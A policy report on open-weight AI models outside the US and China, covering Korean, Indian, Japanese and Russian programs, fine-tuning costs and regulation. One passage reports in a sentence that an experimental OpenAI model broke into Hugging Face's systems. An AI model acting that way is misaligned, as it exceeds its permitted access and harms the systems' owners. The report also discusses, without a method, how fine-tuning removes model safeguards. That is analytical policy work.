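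Motif says it cut the gap to the world's leading models to three to five months (서, 2026, *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입*). That looks optimistic, because Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that even the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Motif 3 was not among the best open models, scoring 47 when Moonshot's Kimi K3 had 57.

Two rough calculations put the lag at six or seven months:

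- The leading model scored about 60 that summer. At the older index's rate of 25 points a year, a 13-point gap is about six months.
- On July 21, a preview of Motif 3 tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro. That model had been available since April at the latest and was about four months behind the frontier then, which makes Motif nearly seven months behind.

Either figure makes Motif 3 frontier-adjacent. Both are also higher than the 38 scored by the preview of Mistral Large 4, which ranked first in October among models from outside the United States and China. Unless Artificial Analysis had rescored Motif 3 before that ranking, the ranking must have left it out, and the best third-country model on the index was Korean. Abu Dhabi's K2 Horizon was probably not a rival, since Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists it at 37.8, well below the 47 reported at its launch.

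Motif 3's score of 47 may be too high, though, because it predates the index's October switch to mostly private or secret-answer tests. If Motif 3 lost 12 to 16 points, as other open models did, it would score between 31 and 35, close to the best downloadable Chinese models but far behind the closed ones.

Its main training run used between a twentieth and a fifth of the compute estimated for Mistral Large 4. The government had lent Motif about 700 chips. If these were all Nvidia B200s running at 30% of peak speed, the run would have taken a little over three weeks. Even K-EXAONE 2.0, the largest of the four models, would have needed 45 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a deal that capped training at that level would probably have allowed every model in the table.

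The next Korean models could be much larger. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a separate program with 4.7 trillion won of public money, most of which will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Participating companies must match the government's investment. The program aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models. Running at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months, about a hundred times the compute used for Motif 3.

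Some Korean experts doubt that the country needs both programs. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who expects companies and public bodies to drop the national model as soon as a better Korean one exists. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the original project was also meant to reach the frontier, but that the frontier has since advanced.

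### India

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about ₹10,372 crore, or $1.25 billion, over five years. The Mission pays private data centers for computing time and offers it to Indian developers at a subsidized price. By early 2026, the program included more than 38,000 GPUs.

In April 2025, the Mission chose Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, as the first company to build a national language model. Sarvam's next release, Sarvam-M, disappointed people who wanted an Indian model because it was adapted from Mistral Small. In early 2026, Sarvam launched two models trained from scratch, then published their weights under Apache 2.0. The larger one has 105 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active, and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens. Those figures imply roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, somewhat less than for Motif 3.

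The Mission had promised Sarvam 4,096 subsidized H100s for six months. At 40% of peak speed, they could have delivered about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 30 times what the 105-billion-parameter model needed. That would support a much larger model than Sarvam has published, so the limit so far seems to be something else, such as a lack of experience, too little good data in Indian languages or slow access to the chips. SK Telecom, by contrast, had about 16 trillion tokens of candidate text and enough computing time for only half of it.

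BharatGen, a publicly funded group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, focuses on India's 22 official languages. Its Param2 model has 17 billion parameters, and the group has funding to work toward a trillion-parameter model. Consensus Drift lists BharatGen among the projects that train models from scratch and publish their weights.

### Japan

Japan has subsidized computing for its model developers since 2024 through a program called GENIAC. At the end of 2025, Japanese media reported a much bigger plan to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on a domestic model with a trillion parameters.

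The National Institute of Informatics, a public research institute in Tokyo, has done the most open work in Japan. In 2024, it released LLM-jp-3, a 172-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on about 2 trillion tokens. Training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as Motif 3, but the institute compared the model with GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022. Korea's later models benefited from two more years of published methods and data.

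Preferred Networks, a private company, also trained its PLaMo models from scratch. According to Axios, it sells specialized versions for finance, healthcare and manufacturing, where a reliable model suited to Japanese business can be more valuable than one that scores high on a general test.

Other Japanese developers build on foreign work. Rakuten, an online retailer, published Japan's largest open model, Rakuten AI 3.0, in March 2026 with GENIAC support. Users who opened its configuration file found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Sakana AI, founded by former Google researchers, claims that its Fugu Ultra system performs at the level of Claude Mythos. The system sends work to American laboratories' models and can swap one for another. This protects Sakana's customers if one laboratory cuts off access, but not if the US government orders all the laboratories to do so.

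### The programs compared

The table gives each country's largest open model, which isn't always its best.

| | South Korea | India | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public chips or money | 2 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs in 2026; 4.7 trillion won for the frontier program from 2027 | About $1.25 billion over five years; more than 38,000 subsidized GPUs | Reported plan for about ¥1 trillion over five years |
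| Largest open model | K-EXAONE 2.0, 750 billion parameters | Sarvam-105B, 105 billion | Rakuten AI 3.0, about 700 billion |
| Training origin | From scratch | From scratch | DeepSeek V3 |
| License | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Measured standing | 31 on the Intelligence Index in August 2026 (Motif 3 scored 47) | Close to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in Sarvam's own tests | Strong in Japanese in Rakuten's own tests |

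The Korean government's 2026 purchase will supply 10,000 recent GPUs, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin, according to 최 (2026), *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*. Naver Cloud is one of three companies that will run them. The state's purchases are small beside a wider plan to bring up to 260,000 Nvidia GPUs into the country, which Nvidia reaffirmed in November, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026). The government also paid for K-EXAONE, a model intended to serve Koreans, but almost anyone can use it. LG AI Research says it switched the model to the Apache license to allow commercial use without restrictions, and the model page, *K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B*, lists ten languages, including Japanese and Vietnamese.

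Canada has one developer of comparable weight, Cohere, which sells its Command models to businesses that want to run AI on their own machines.

### What the law requires of these developers

Few middle powers could enforce a limit on their own developers under their existing laws. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for rules on general-purpose AI in the European Union and 19 countries and territories, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru. They included only jurisdictions where no developer had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. France was a borderline case because of Mistral, and Canada because of Cohere.

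The researchers also wanted a spread of regions and chose places whose languages they could read. They then scored each one on factors such as economic weight, computing infrastructure and diplomacy to check that the sample covered a wide range. Because the sample isn't random, its percentages describe these twenty jurisdictions and not middle powers in general.

They counted individual provisions in four areas:

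- assessing risks to a whole sector or society
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them
- banning certain uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

The researchers gave a government credit only if its official texts, published by July 30, 2026, assigned someone a specific task or imposed a specific ban. When a complete search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. They excluded defense and national security, where much of the law is secret.

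Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Bans on uses of AI were nearly four times as common as bans on model capabilities, so most bans apply only once somebody misuses a system. Several governments had set up bodies to test models, but almost none could act on their findings.

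This count gives a minor reporting form the same weight as a major prohibition. It also lists France and Germany separately from the EU, whose AI Act binds both. Neither problem affects the finding about evaluation duties, which matters most for a two-party deal. A limit on release requires someone to test the model before the developer publishes it, and no country in the sample outside the EU required such testing.

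South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The South Korean model Motif 3 used about a hundredth of that compute, so the requirement doesn't cover it. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties, and India relies mainly on voluntary guidelines and older laws.

### New capability or local versions?

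Most sovereign models are local adaptations of somebody else's. Of the 40 language-model projects in the think tank's count that disclose how they work, 19 adapt an existing open model, 17 train from scratch and four do both. Meta's Llama is the most common starting point, and Consensus Drift names Chile's Latam-GPT and Taiwan's TAIDE among the projects that use it. Singapore's SEA-LION has used Qwen. These projects can make a model much better in Thai or Spanish, but they add little to the hacking or biology capabilities already available worldwide.

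Training from scratch doesn't guarantee new capability either. Solar Open 2 does best on Korean tests, where Upstage reports that it had the highest average of the models compared. Motif 3 is good at using software tools but weaker in science. It scored 6.6% on a test of research-level physics, about half of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 12.9%, according to Motif Technologies' model page, *Motif 3*.

The case for taking these programs more seriously rests mostly on South Korea. Thirty people at Motif used about 700 borrowed chips to build a model that tied with one of China's best models from the spring, and they published it under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and change it. India has promised a single startup several times as many chips. If others can repeat Motif's result, a dozen governments could afford to build a similar model.

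Like Mistral Large 4, the Korean models would matter much more to dangerous users if a US–China deal stopped new Chinese releases. The supply of open models may shrink even without a deal, since Meta has kept its newest model closed and Alibaba has hinted that it may do the same. Governments that now adapt Llama or Qwen would then have to settle for aging models or pay to train their own. Of the 50 language-model projects in the count, 43 have published their weights or plan to.

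## What can Russia and other sanctioned states build?

Russia's largest bank, Sber, trains language models with hundreds of billions of parameters and releases them for free. On November 26, 2026, it launched GigaChat 4 and published the weights under the permissive MIT license. The Russian state owns half of Sber plus one voting share, and the United States has imposed blocking sanctions on the bank (Faisal, 2026, *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*). The United States and its allies have also barred sales of advanced chips to Russia since 2022. GigaChat 4 therefore gives a fair idea of what a large country can build without US approval.

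### Three Russian developers

GigaChat 4 is a mixture of experts with 708 billion parameters, about 41 billion of them active for each token. Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, reports that Sber raised its target for the main training run from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. If it met that target, the usual rule gives:

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

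That is at the bottom of the plausible range for Mistral Large 4 and about three times the estimate for South Korea's A.X K2. Sber also published the base model, along with intermediate checkpoints like those MBZUAI published for K2 Horizon.

*GigaChat Family* (2025) describes an earlier generation of models that Sber built from scratch, and *Business Report* (2025) says Sber also built GigaChat 3 from scratch. Sber's promotional text on ITWeb, *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), calls the newest model's architecture "proprietary", but 16 of its 64 attention layers use a method published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

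The internet company Yandex has moved from adapting Chinese models to training its own. In early 2025, it began training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In September 2026, it published two models that it had trained from scratch, Alice AI Search Pretrain (CNews, *«Яндекс» выложил в открытый доступ Alice AI Search Pretrain*, 2026) and AliceAI-Foundation. AliceAI-Foundation has 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* (Darth Sahara, 2026) describes it as an experiment on the way to a larger reasoning model. To train from scratch, Yandex had to rebuild its collection of text and double the share of factual web pages.

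T-Bank, an online bank, still adapts existing models. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), the paper on its best-known model, argues that careful adaptation of a strong multilingual model is a practical route for languages with limited resources. T-Bank adapted Alibaba's Qwen3. It released its newest models, T-Decision-1, in five sizes on December 1, 2026. They choose among given answers and attach a probability to the choice rather than writing text, which suits jobs like sorting customers' messages. Kommersant's *«Т-Технологии» выложили в открытый доступ экономные модели* (2026) calls Qwen3.8 the "base" for the largest, so T-Bank probably started from a Chinese model again.

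| Model | Maker | Parameters (active per token) | License | Starting point | Compute the maker used (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GigaChat 4 | Sber | 708 billion (41 billion) | MIT | Sber's own training | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |
| GigaChat 4 37B | Sber | 37 billion (4 billion) | Noncommercial, for individuals | Probably Sber's own training | – |
| AliceAI-Foundation | Yandex | 80 billion (3 billion) | Apache 2.0 | Trained from scratch | 3 × 10²³ |
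| T-pro 2.0 | T-Bank | 32 billion (all) | Apache 2.0 | Alibaba's Qwen3 | 8 × 10²¹ |
| T-Decision-1 | T-Bank | 0.8 to 27 billion | Apache 2.0 | Apparently Alibaba's Qwen3.8 (27B size) | – |

### How good the models are

According to Faisal, nobody outside Sber had tested GigaChat 4 by November 28, so every score for it comes from Sber. Russia has a public benchmark called MERA, but it is run by an industry group that Sber helped found, and its entry for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra came from the GigaChat team.

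Sber's scores allow a rough estimate of the lag. The table pairs each of three scores with an early American model that reached the same level. The American scores come from the models' makers.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | Earlier American model | Approximate lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 71% | GPT-5.3-Codex, 77%, February 2026 | 9 months |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 81% | Claude Opus 4.5, 81%, November 2025 | 12 months |
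| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 24% | Grok 4, 25%, July 2025 | 16 months |

On these figures, GigaChat 4 is near the edge of the frontier-adjacent category, like Mistral Large 4. The real lag is probably longer, because all three tests have been public for a year or more and developers have had time to tune models to them.

GigaChat 4 scored 35% on DeepSWE, a newer test of long software projects, compared with 74% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Faisal also points out that Sber's comparison leaves out the strongest open models, such as Kimi K3.

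Scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. Sber's model page, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, lists that model, the previous flagship, at 43% on SWE-bench Verified and 13% on Terminal-Bench. The GigaChat 4 report, as relayed by Antipov, lists it at 65% and 30%. The higher scores may belong to a separate reasoning version, but comparing GigaChat 4 with the lower ones would greatly overstate Sber's progress.

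These models do best in Russian. ITWeb reports that GigaChat 4 scored 86 points in Russian dialogue, against 82 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Yandex reports that its model ranked first on eight of ten tests of knowledge and expertise, though Yandex wrote some of the tests. T-Bank also used its own benchmark for T-Decision-1 and admits that choosing different tasks could have changed the ranking.

### How much computing power Russia has

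Sber very probably trained GigaChat 3.5 Ultra on chips that it acquired or rented despite the sanctions, or on recent Chinese ones. According to Sber's model page, the company trained it in "native FP8", an 8-bit number format. Nvidia's A100, the best chip that Russian companies could buy before the 2022 sanctions, has no hardware for that format. The H100 does, but Nvidia began shipping it only after it had stopped selling to Russia.

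The amount of training also suggests that Sber used more computing power than its known A100s could provide. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would have needed about 19 months to train GigaChat 4, yet Sber released it only about four months after GigaChat 3.5. About 1,600 H100s could have trained the model in three months.

Public evidence for the whole country is patchy:

| Source of computing power | Evidence | H100-equivalents | How certain |
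| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yandex's three clusters from 2021 | About 3,800 A100s, from public supercomputer listings | 1,200 | Good for the purchase, weaker for how many still work |
| Sber's two clusters from 2019 and 2021 | About 1,200 V100s and 800 A100s, from the same listings | 400 | The same |
| Servers shipped through India in 2024 | Trade records reported by Bloomberg | Up to 8,900 | Good for the servers, poor for the chips inside and the final users |
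| Chinese chips | No reliable public count | Unknown | – |
| Rented foreign cloud | No reliable public count | Unknown | – |

The Indian shipments are the best-documented case of buying through an intermediary. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that the Mumbai drug company Shreya Life Sciences had exported 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months. Each server can hold eight AI chips, and the upper figure assumes that all of them were H100s.

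The known sources add up to at most about 10,500 H100-equivalents, similar to the computing power of the French site where Mistral trained Large 4. Other purchases could make the true total several times larger, while worn-out chips and half-empty servers could make it smaller. Even 50,000 would be about 0.1% of the world's AI computing power.

Chinese chips probably don't change this much, because China's own developers are short of them. Renting chips is harder to rule out. The November 2026 US rule on data centers serving arms-embargoed countries covers Russia and Iran as well as China, but applies only above the equivalent of about 760 H100s. That many H100s could train a model like GigaChat 4 in around six months.

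The Russian government's ambitions are modest by world standards. Its national AI strategy, as amended in 2024, aims to raise the combined power of the country's supercomputers from 73 petaflops in 2022 to 1,000 by 2030. About 25,000 H100s would be enough to meet that target.

### Adapting a model takes far less

Chip sanctions hinder training a model from scratch much more than adapting an existing one. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. Russia's T-Bank then adapted it, using about 40 billion tokens in the main stage, according to the bank's model page. That is about 900 times fewer, and one server with eight H100s could complete that stage in about a month.

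Running a large model also takes hardware, but not much. Sber suggests running GigaChat 4 on two servers with eight H100s each, and the 37-billion-parameter version fits on one H100. A government that can smuggle in a few dozen chips can adapt and run most published models, even if it could never train one.

Iran is mostly in that position. Its best-documented language models are small adaptations of American ones. The University of Tehran made PersianMind from Meta's Llama 2, and the Part AI Research Center made Dorna from Llama 3. Iran's best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, reached about 0.56 petaflops when it opened in 2021. Around 14 H100s can match that on the same kind of arithmetic. Private or military clusters may be larger, but no sound public estimate of them exists.

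The good evidence on North Korea concerns its use of foreign models, which does not require it to train any of its own. Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024 that a North Korean hacking group had used language models for research and for drafting phishing messages. In August 2025, Anthropic described North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies.

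### Why sanctions cut both ways

Washington can threaten to withhold chips that G42 in Abu Dhabi expects to receive, but it has no such leverage over Sber, which no longer has an American supplier. The United States could offer to relax sanctions instead, but it imposed most of them over the war in Ukraine, and it would be hard to trade them for restraint on AI alone. European governments would also have to lift theirs.

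The US government has mostly not used its leverage over Hugging Face, the New York-based site through which Sber distributes GigaChat. If it made the site remove the weights, fewer people would find them, but Sber could host the files itself.

The same sanctions leave Russia with few chips, which limits how much damage it could do to a deal on training. A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would already affect Sber's plans, because training GigaChat 4 took about half that much. If the earlier figure of 11 trillion tokens refers to GigaChat 3.5, Sber increased its training compute about 2.7 times in one generation, and another such increase would exceed the ceiling. Reaching a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about nine months, even with all the computing power in the table gathered in one place.

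Russia could more easily undermine a limit on model releases. Sber has published the flagship model of each recent GigaChat generation, and a state-controlled bank under sanctions has little reason to stop because Washington objects. Like Mistral Large 4 and the Korean models, GigaChat would matter more if a deal ended Chinese releases.

Beijing has more influence. It could press Chinese companies to withhold chips from Russian buyers, and if Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, T-Bank would be left with aging base models. Sber and Yandex could keep training models, but they would have fewer new methods to borrow if Chinese laboratories also stopped publishing papers. In January 2025, President Vladimir Putin ordered the government and Sber to deepen AI cooperation with China, which will increase Russia's dependence on it.

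There is some evidence that Chinese companies will cut off Russians when their own interests are at risk. In December 2023, Washington threatened to penalize foreign banks that financed Russia's military suppliers, and several large Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments. But trade continued through smaller banks and middlemen. Beijing would also have to be willing to strain its relations with Moscow to get Russian compliance, and nothing on the public record suggests that it has raised the matter.

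### What Moscow has said about limits

Russian officials have generally opposed new binding limits on military AI. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea voting against. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough and that any discussion belongs in an older forum in Geneva, where decisions require consensus and Russia therefore has a veto.

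In civilian AI, the Russian government emphasizes sovereignty. Putin argued in November 2025 that Russia must not depend on foreign models and called for a national task force on generative AI. A ceiling that kept Russia behind the United States and China would conflict with that aim.

Russia has been more willing to support statements that China helps to write. In a joint statement in May 2024, Putin and Xi promised regular consultations on AI and condemned the use of technological monopolies and sanctions to hold back other countries. Russia and Iran both belong to the BRICS group, whose leaders called in July 2025 for the United Nations to lead on AI governance. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed that same month, is another possible way to involve Russia in AI governance. None of these commits Russia to limiting what it trains or publishes.

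Russia matters most to a deal about nuclear weapons. It has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and it did not join the United States, Britain, France and China in promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. A promise between the United States and China alone would not cover that arsenal, and Russia would not need a frontier model to automate part of its command system.

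## What can individuals and small groups do with models already published?

With about $10 of rented computing time, one person can change how a published model writes, how well it handles a particular language and which requests it refuses. Making the model much more capable in general is far harder, so what individuals can do still depends mostly on how good the model was at release.

### Why adapting a model costs so little

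Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a technique that Microsoft researchers published in 2021, leaves the original matrix W alone and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + B × A

B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a full-sized grid of corrections, but together they contain only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as W. The shared dimension, 16, is called the rank. A higher rank allows more complicated corrections, but a low one is often enough. The American startup Thinking Machines Lab reported in September 2025 that LoRA works as well as ordinary fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

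LoRA mainly saves memory. Training software usually needs about 16 bytes for each parameter it adjusts, because it also stores which way to move the parameter and how it has moved recently. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, would therefore take about 430 gigabytes, or six H100s. With LoRA, the frozen parameters need only two bytes each, or 54 gigabytes, so they and the corrections fit on one H100. If the user compresses the frozen parameters to half a byte each, a good gaming card may be enough.

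The saving in computation comes mostly from using less text. LoRA takes about four operations per parameter per token, compared with six for ordinary training. Adapting the same model on 50 million tokens, the equivalent of several hundred books, takes:

4 × (27 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

One H100 running at 40% of peak speed would finish in under four hours, which would cost about $11 at a rental price of $3 an hour. Training a model of this size from scratch on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3, would take about a million times as much computation and cost around $12 million.

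Real projects have cost about as little. In January 2025, a team led by Stanford researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions collected from a Google model. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $21 at the same rate, excluding the researchers' time and failed attempts. The model went from solving about a quarter of the problems in an American mathematics competition to about half.

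The largest open models are too large for a hobbyist's own equipment. Kimi K3 requires at least five servers with eight H100s each, so adapting it would cost at least $120 an hour. A small company could still afford that for a few days.

### Who adapts models, and how quickly

Hugging Face's *Models* lists about 3.2 million public models. Many are derivatives, or altered versions of someone else's model. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reported that Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen in August 2026, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. By December 1, Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Google's models came second in August with 82,506. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face, says roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day in the first seven months of the year.

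These totals depend heavily on the definition of a derivative. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged Qwen. Many derivatives contain no new training. Their makers have only compressed a model or converted it to a format that suits home computers.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter count that leaves out most such conversions and any model with five or fewer downloads. In January 2024, European models, mainly Mistral's, made up 58% of new derivatives, and Qwen made up 1%. Meta's Llama peaked at 44% that August and has since fallen to 11%. By February 2026, Qwen's share had risen to 69%. In about two years, the usual starting point for new derivatives has moved from European models to American ones and then to Chinese ones.

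Few derivatives are widely used. About half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular account for almost half of all downloads. But independent developers together account for a growing share of downloads, which Hugging Face reports rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Some build on each other's work. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads go to models that developers have altered at least twice.

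Adapted versions can also reach more people than the original. On Hugging Face's live list, an Austrian research group's compressed version of a recent DeepSeek model had 1.38 million downloads, compared with 117,000 for DeepSeek's own file. Most of this activity comes soon after a release. Users engage with a new model for about six weeks on average, and *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025) finds that the community seems to make most of the useful improvements in about a month.

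### What fine-tuning adds, and what it rarely adds

Fine-tuning works well for changing a model's tone, improving its performance in a language it can already partly use, and making it reliable at a narrow task such as sorting legal documents. It can also change what the model refuses to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. It adds that many users lack the skill or motive to remove them, so the main worry is determined malicious users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards.

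People can have good reasons to want fewer refusals. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyze some of the malicious code. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

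Broad new capabilities are much rarer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper which found that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities" and usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over them. This suggests that the Stanford team's 1,000 examples mostly helped the model use mathematics it had already learned.

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing tested a similar idea in April 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given hundreds. The extra training had apparently made existing abilities more dependable without creating new ones. Nvidia researchers disputed this a month later. After much longer training, their model solved some problems that its base model never solved in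 any number of attempts. The limit probably holds for somebody spending $20 but is weaker for a group that can pay for weeks of training on many chips.

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become by fine-tuning it to be as capable as its staff could make it in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from that April, and was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI had an interest in finding its release safe, but its staff also had far more skill and computing power than most people who download a model.

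A developer can limit what people can do with a published model by leaving dangerous material out of its original training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of their training data, and the resulting models stayed poor at the subject even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of it. But the models could still use the information when somebody included it with the question. Developers also have to do this filtering before release, so it does nothing about models that people have already downloaded.

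The general ability available to individuals and small groups through published models is high and keeps rising. By the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026. The lag may be longer on tests with secret questions, where open models did worse in October. People who adapt open models get most of their progress by switching to the next release.

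Small groups can also do more with a model without changing its weights. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can let it run code, open files and act by itself. An amateur can improve this software on an ordinary laptop, and counts of derivative models would not include the result.

### Who could regulate this

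Criminal law can punish harmful uses without controlling the models. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A British bill introduced in February 2025 went beyond images to the tools, making it a crime to create, possess or distribute AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images. That approach works for tools with one obvious criminal purpose, but it is harder to apply to a model that is good at finding security flaws, because defenders can use it too.

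Rules for AI developers mostly don't cover individuals. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is about 600,000 times the compute used in the $11 run above. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, cover software but exempt free, open-source software supplied outside a business. A company that builds a hobbyist's model into its product could be liable for harm the model causes, but the hobbyist usually would not be.

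A rule about a particular model also needs to define when an altered copy stops being that model. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek's models in civilian federal purchasing. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, found it unclear how the order applied to fine-tuned versions or to models trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

Hosting platforms are easier to find than individual users, and they can act in days. The best-documented test involves Civitai, an American site for sharing image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found more than 34,000 downloadable models, most of them on Civitai, made to generate images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded these models more than 15 million times since November 2022.

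In May 2025, Civitai banned all such models. It cited pressure from payment companies as well as new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that the site then deleted at least 50,000 models.

Users had begun copying the models before the deadline. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that by July they had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The uploaders gave the files generic names and kept a separate index so others could find them. Hugging Face banned sexual content made without consent, but had no explicit rule against models of real people. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the files were still there more than a week after 404 Media's report.

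The known copies amounted to about a tenth of the models Civitai had deleted, and they were harder to find, so the ban probably reduced casual use. A 90% reduction would be valuable for these models because each one typically imitates one person. It would be much less useful for a model that could help somebody make a weapon, since one surviving copy would be enough to provide that help.

Hugging Face removes some models at its own discretion. It took down several that imitated Xi Jinping singing, partly under its rule against impersonation, but kept similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. The company is American, so the US government could order it to apply a clearer rule. China's main equivalent is ModelScope, which Alibaba runs. Together, the two governments could make a banned model hard to find on the biggest sites,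 but users could still share it through smaller sites in third countries or directly with each other.

Payment companies had leverage over Civitai because it was a business with customers, but they have none over volunteers who give models away. Cloud companies could in principle refuse to rent chips for harmful projects, but a four-hour job on one chip looks like thousands of others, and people who use their own gaming cards don't need a cloud company.

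License terms are an even weaker constraint. Many leading open models, including Qwen and DeepSeek, have used the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licenses. Some developers add conditions. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists bans on certain uses, branding requirements and separate agreements for large businesses, but notes that courts have not tested many of these terms. A developer can sue a large company that breaks a license, but it would struggle to identify an anonymous user, and a license is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

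The two powers have much more influence over new base models. In February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 70% of the new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's count and European models for 4%, which leaves about a quarter for American models. The count covers developers from only those three regions, so it omits South Korea and the Gulf, but the great majority of derivatives evidently start from an American or Chinese model. If both countries stopped publishing new models, most hobbyists would have to switch to models from another country or to one that volunteers had trained from scratch.

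Neither government has chosen to halt new open-source releases. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla. China's draft export rules of October would approve open-source releases automatically, according to Brand and Lambert. Even a complete halt would leave the existing models in circulation. Qwen 3.8 27B, which runs on a single chip, has about 7.5 million downloads on Hugging Face's current list.

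## How does training over the internet work, and how far has it got?

In decentralized training, computers with different owners train one model together over the ordinary internet. Groups of strangers have trained language models from scratch this way. The largest completed run on record appears to be Covenant-72B, which the startup Covenant AI reported in March 2026. It is about as good as a model Meta released in 2023, so the results of decentralized training are still years behind the frontier.

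### The obstacle

The simplest way to train a model on many machines is to give each one a complete copy. Each machine processes its own share of the text and computes a gradient, the set of numbers describing how every parameter should change. The machines then average their gradients and all make the same update. Inside a data center, links of 100 gigabits per second or more make the averaging quick, but a typical home connection uploads at around 60 megabits per second.

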